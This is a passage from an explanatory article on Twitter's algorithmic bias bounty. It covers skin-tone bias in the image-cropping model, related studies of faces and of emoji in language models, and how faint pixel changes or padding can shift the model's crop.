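| Meaning of "+17%" | Wins for light emoji per 100 pairs |
|---|---|
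| 17 percentage points above 50% | 67 |
| 17% more than 50% | 58.5 |

A rate of 67% would show a larger gap than any Twitter's own researchers found between groups of people, while 58.5% would be close to their result for women against men. Di Cicco's results file lists every pair and its winner, so anyone can recount the wins.

The count also records only the crop point, not what the preview showed. Many emoji are so nearly symmetrical that they might have triggered Twitter's rule for centring the crop. If two round faces were stacked, the preview might then have cut through both, whatever their skin tone.

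### Contrast as an explanation

Di Cicco thought that light emoji probably had better contrast, and that contrast might also explain why dark emoji beat medium ones, but he ran no experiments on the cause.

Contrast within the drawing fits the pattern better than contrast with a plain background. Dark eyes stand out on light skin and white teeth on dark skin, while medium skin contrasts less with either. Contrast with the background cannot explain the whole pattern, because dark emoji would then stand out most on white and light emoji on black, with medium emoji in between in both cases.

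Yee and colleagues had a similar suspicion about photos because the crop point sometimes landed on a person's eye. In a preliminary comparison with few photos, the model chose Asian faces over white ones about 60% of the time (±4 points). The two groups differed little in skin tone, but the Asian people generally had darker eyes.

Di Cicco's data would allow a partial check, because many of the emoji are hands, which have no eyes or teeth. If light hands won as often as light faces, facial features could not be the main cause. Another check would be to repaint the emoji in shades of blue. If pale blue beat dark blue by the same margin, the model would be responding to brightness rather than to skin in particular. People who chose darker emoji would still have them cropped out more often.

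### Real faces and real photos

Di Cicco suggested testing natural photos next. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, later ran a similar experiment on faces, without stickers. They stacked 739 standardised portraits in pairs, with a white gap between them, and ran 22,500 pairs through Twitter's model. They then gave each face an Elo rating, a score used to rank chess players, which rises with every win and rises more when the opponent is highly rated.

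The average ratings gave a light-skinned face a 60.73% chance of beating a dark-skinned one. Thong and colleagues also measured hue, and a face with redder skin had a 58.25% chance of beating one with yellower skin. Both differences were statistically significant. They found no significant difference between light yellowish skin and dark reddish skin, so a preference for red can apparently offset one for lightness. If Twitter's artists drew the dark emoji redder than the medium ones, hue could explain why the dark ones won.

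These results make it more likely that the preference di Cicco found in the model is not limited to cartoons. They also weaken the idea that background contrast causes the preference, because contrast with a white background should favour dark skin. The informal test that had favoured Black faces on white backgrounds had only 92 trials, so its sampling error was about ten points. However, the portraits don't isolate skin colour as well as the five versions of a thumbs-up emoji do, because two people also differ in many other ways.

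Neither experiment shows whether Twitter's system would crop to a sticker or a real face when an image contains both. Di Cicco reasonably expected it to crop to the face, but the red-carpet photos in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* give some reason for doubt, since logos and accessories often drew Twitter's crop point away from a face. A brightly coloured sticker might do the same. This was a weakness of Twitter's system in particular. On the same 336 photos, Google's tool failed to include the whole face only three times, and Apple's model produced a face-centred crop every time.

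### How much harm, and how many points

Di Cicco called the risk of harm "extremely low". One toned sticker could push another out of the preview only when a photo had at least two of them, too far apart for both to fit, which must have been rare.

When the model did crop out an emoji, the loss could be personal. *Self representation on Twitter using emoji skin color modifiers* compared the emoji in people's posts with their profile photos. The great majority of emoji with a chosen skin tone matched the user's skin, and people with darker skin in their photos used the tones more often. If people chose stickers in the same way, the model would most often crop out emoji that stood for the person posting.

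Di Cicco also raised the possibility of leaving stickers out of the saliency calculation and applying them afterwards. Twitter could then have chosen the crop from the original photo, so the emoji's skin tone would not have affected it. But the preview might have cut off a sticker that the joke depended on.

Like every entrant, di Cicco had to suggest a score:

| Factor | Value | Di Cicco's reason |
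|---|---|---|
| Base points | 20 | Unintentional under-representation |
| Damage | 1.15 | Low impact on wellbeing, but on a marginalised community |
| Affected users | 1.2 | Could affect any Twitter user |
| Likelihood | 1.0 | Extremely rare |
| Exploitability | 1.3 | Needs no programming skill |
| Clarity | 1.0 | Detailed instructions, but not fully convincing evidence |
| Justification | 1.0 | Artificial images and little detail on the harm |

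These multiply to 20 × 1.15 × 1.2 × 1 × 1.3 × 1 × 1, or about 35.9 points. Di Cicco gives the damage factor of 1.15 as the average of 1 and 1.2, but that average is 1.1, which lowers the total to 34.3. The exploitability factor is also doubtful, because the contest's rules applied it to intentional harm and di Cicco had claimed the base points for unintentional harm. Without it, the corrected score is 26.4.

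The entry on twelve languages by mattjdavis, which won no prize, had a suggested score of at least 93. Entrants graded themselves by their own standards, so that score is hardly comparable with di Cicco's. Di Cicco's modest scoring evidently did not hurt the entry, which won the prize for innovation even though di Cicco had claimed no points for creativity. The judges seem to have valued the idea more than the size of the harm. In the award post, which Leow reproduces, Twitter praised the entry for showing how "well-meaning adjustments to photos" can shift what the model picks out.

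### Toned emoji in language models

Di Cicco tested which of two pictures would draw the crop. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) instead examines emoji in ordinary text, testing whether the skin tone changes the meaning that a language model attaches to the emoji. The model receives a toned emoji as one character code for the figure and another for the skin tone. It receives no pixels, so contrast cannot affect the result.

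They studied small open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. One disparity was in how the models split text into chunks called tokens, which happens before they process its meaning. Inputs with more tokens take more computation to process. Mistral used five tokens for the dark skin tone and two for each of the others, while the other three families used the same number for every tone.

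Li and colleagues then took 82 emoji of people in different roles and measured whether each model's internal representation of them was closer to a set of "good" emoji or a set of "bad" ones. Llama and Qwen associated light-skinned figures with the good set more strongly than dark-skinned ones, and Mistral did the opposite. On standard word-association tests covering subjects such as gender, race and age, the results for Llama and Mistral reversed, with Llama linking darker tones to the more positive concepts and Mistral linking lighter ones. The direction of the association therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Both tests measure internal representations, so they don't establish that a model would treat a user differently because of an emoji.

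### The nearly invisible pixels

The winner of the Most Generalizable prize stayed anonymous but thanked the University of Southern California's engineering school for teaching them image processing. According to the award post, the entrant "was able to alter the algorithm's preferences" by adding nearly invisible pixels to an image. Hi-Network, relaying Twitter's September summary, describes adding padding around an image so that it avoids the cropping feature.

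The two descriptions fit together if the entrant added a faint border. Such a border could work in several ways.

Padding could change the picture's shape. A photo 600 pixels wide and 1,200 high loses most of its height in a preview 600 wide and 336 high. With about 770 pixels of padding on each side, it would have the same proportions as the preview, so the software would have nothing to trim, whichever part of the photo the model scored highest. If the padding matched the app's background, readers would barely see it, although the photo would look smaller.

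A border could also change the saliency scores, which depend partly on an item's surroundings. It might move the highest score to another person, or make the two halves similar enough to trigger the rule for cropping around the centre.

Twitter's wording suggests that the scores changed, and its judges had access to the entry. But neither account says how many images the entrant tried, how often the change worked or whether the entrant could choose the new crop point. The prize is therefore good evidence that the trick worked on some images, but only weak evidence of how reliable it was.

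### Why tiny changes can move a crop

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to mislead a model. A simplified case shows why the alteration can be so small. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, *s* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*. If someone changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε Σ |*wᵢ*|. Each term is tiny, but a photo of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million of them, so the total can be large.

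In an invented example, each weight has a size of 0.00001 and each pixel changes by one step on a brightness scale of 255, or about 0.004. The score then rises by about 0.04, enough to overturn a lead of 0.82 to 0.80. Random specks of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about a thousandth as much. A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum but behaves much like one when the changes are small enough.

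Twitter's cropping rule made this easier, because an attacker only had to raise one point's saliency score slightly above another's.

Researchers had demonstrated such attacks before the contest. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models (2019)* introduced a method that needed only partial information about a model and made changes too subtle for people to notice. A photographer might also make such changes for a legitimate reason, to keep a copyright notice visible after cropping. Doshisha University's *Enhancing Automatic Image Cropping Models with Advanced Adversarial Techniques* covers adversarial examples for cropping models and mentions a 2020 lawsuit over a Twitter crop that hid a photo's copyright information.

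Tricks that work on a test copy of the model may fail on a live service. Platforms commonly compress uploaded photos, which can erase faint changes scattered across an image. A wide border would be more likely to survive compression.

### A biased preference and a manipulable one

Di Cicco and the anonymous entrant found different kinds of flaw. Di Cicco's result concerns a biased preference, where a model favours one group across many ordinary images without anyone trying to make it do so. The anonymous entrant's result concerns a manipulable preference, where someone can change the model's choice by altering an image in a way that should not matter. The anonymous entrant's method could apply to photos of any subject, because every image has pixels to alter and edges to pad.

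A model can be biased or easy to manipulate without being both. One that chose Black and white faces equally often might still switch between them after a faint change to the picture. A rule that always kept the top of the photo would be very hard to influence with faint pixels, but it would regularly crop out people in the front row. Finding a bias requires comparing groups across many images, while finding a weakness to manipulation requires comparing the same image before and after a change.

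Someone could still manipulate photos to harm a group, for instance by altering them so that the preview always left out the Black people in them. Stickers might be a cruder way to do this, and di Cicco noted that someone could also exploit the emoji bias intentionally using only the Android app. The same methods could keep a person in the preview whom the model would otherwise crop out.

The crop can be easier to move toward some faces than others. If the model already scores light-skinned faces slightly higher, moving the crop from a dark-skinned face to a light-skinned one will usually take a smaller change to the image than moving it the other way. An experimenter could measure this by finding the smallest change that moves the crop in each direction, over many pairs of faces.
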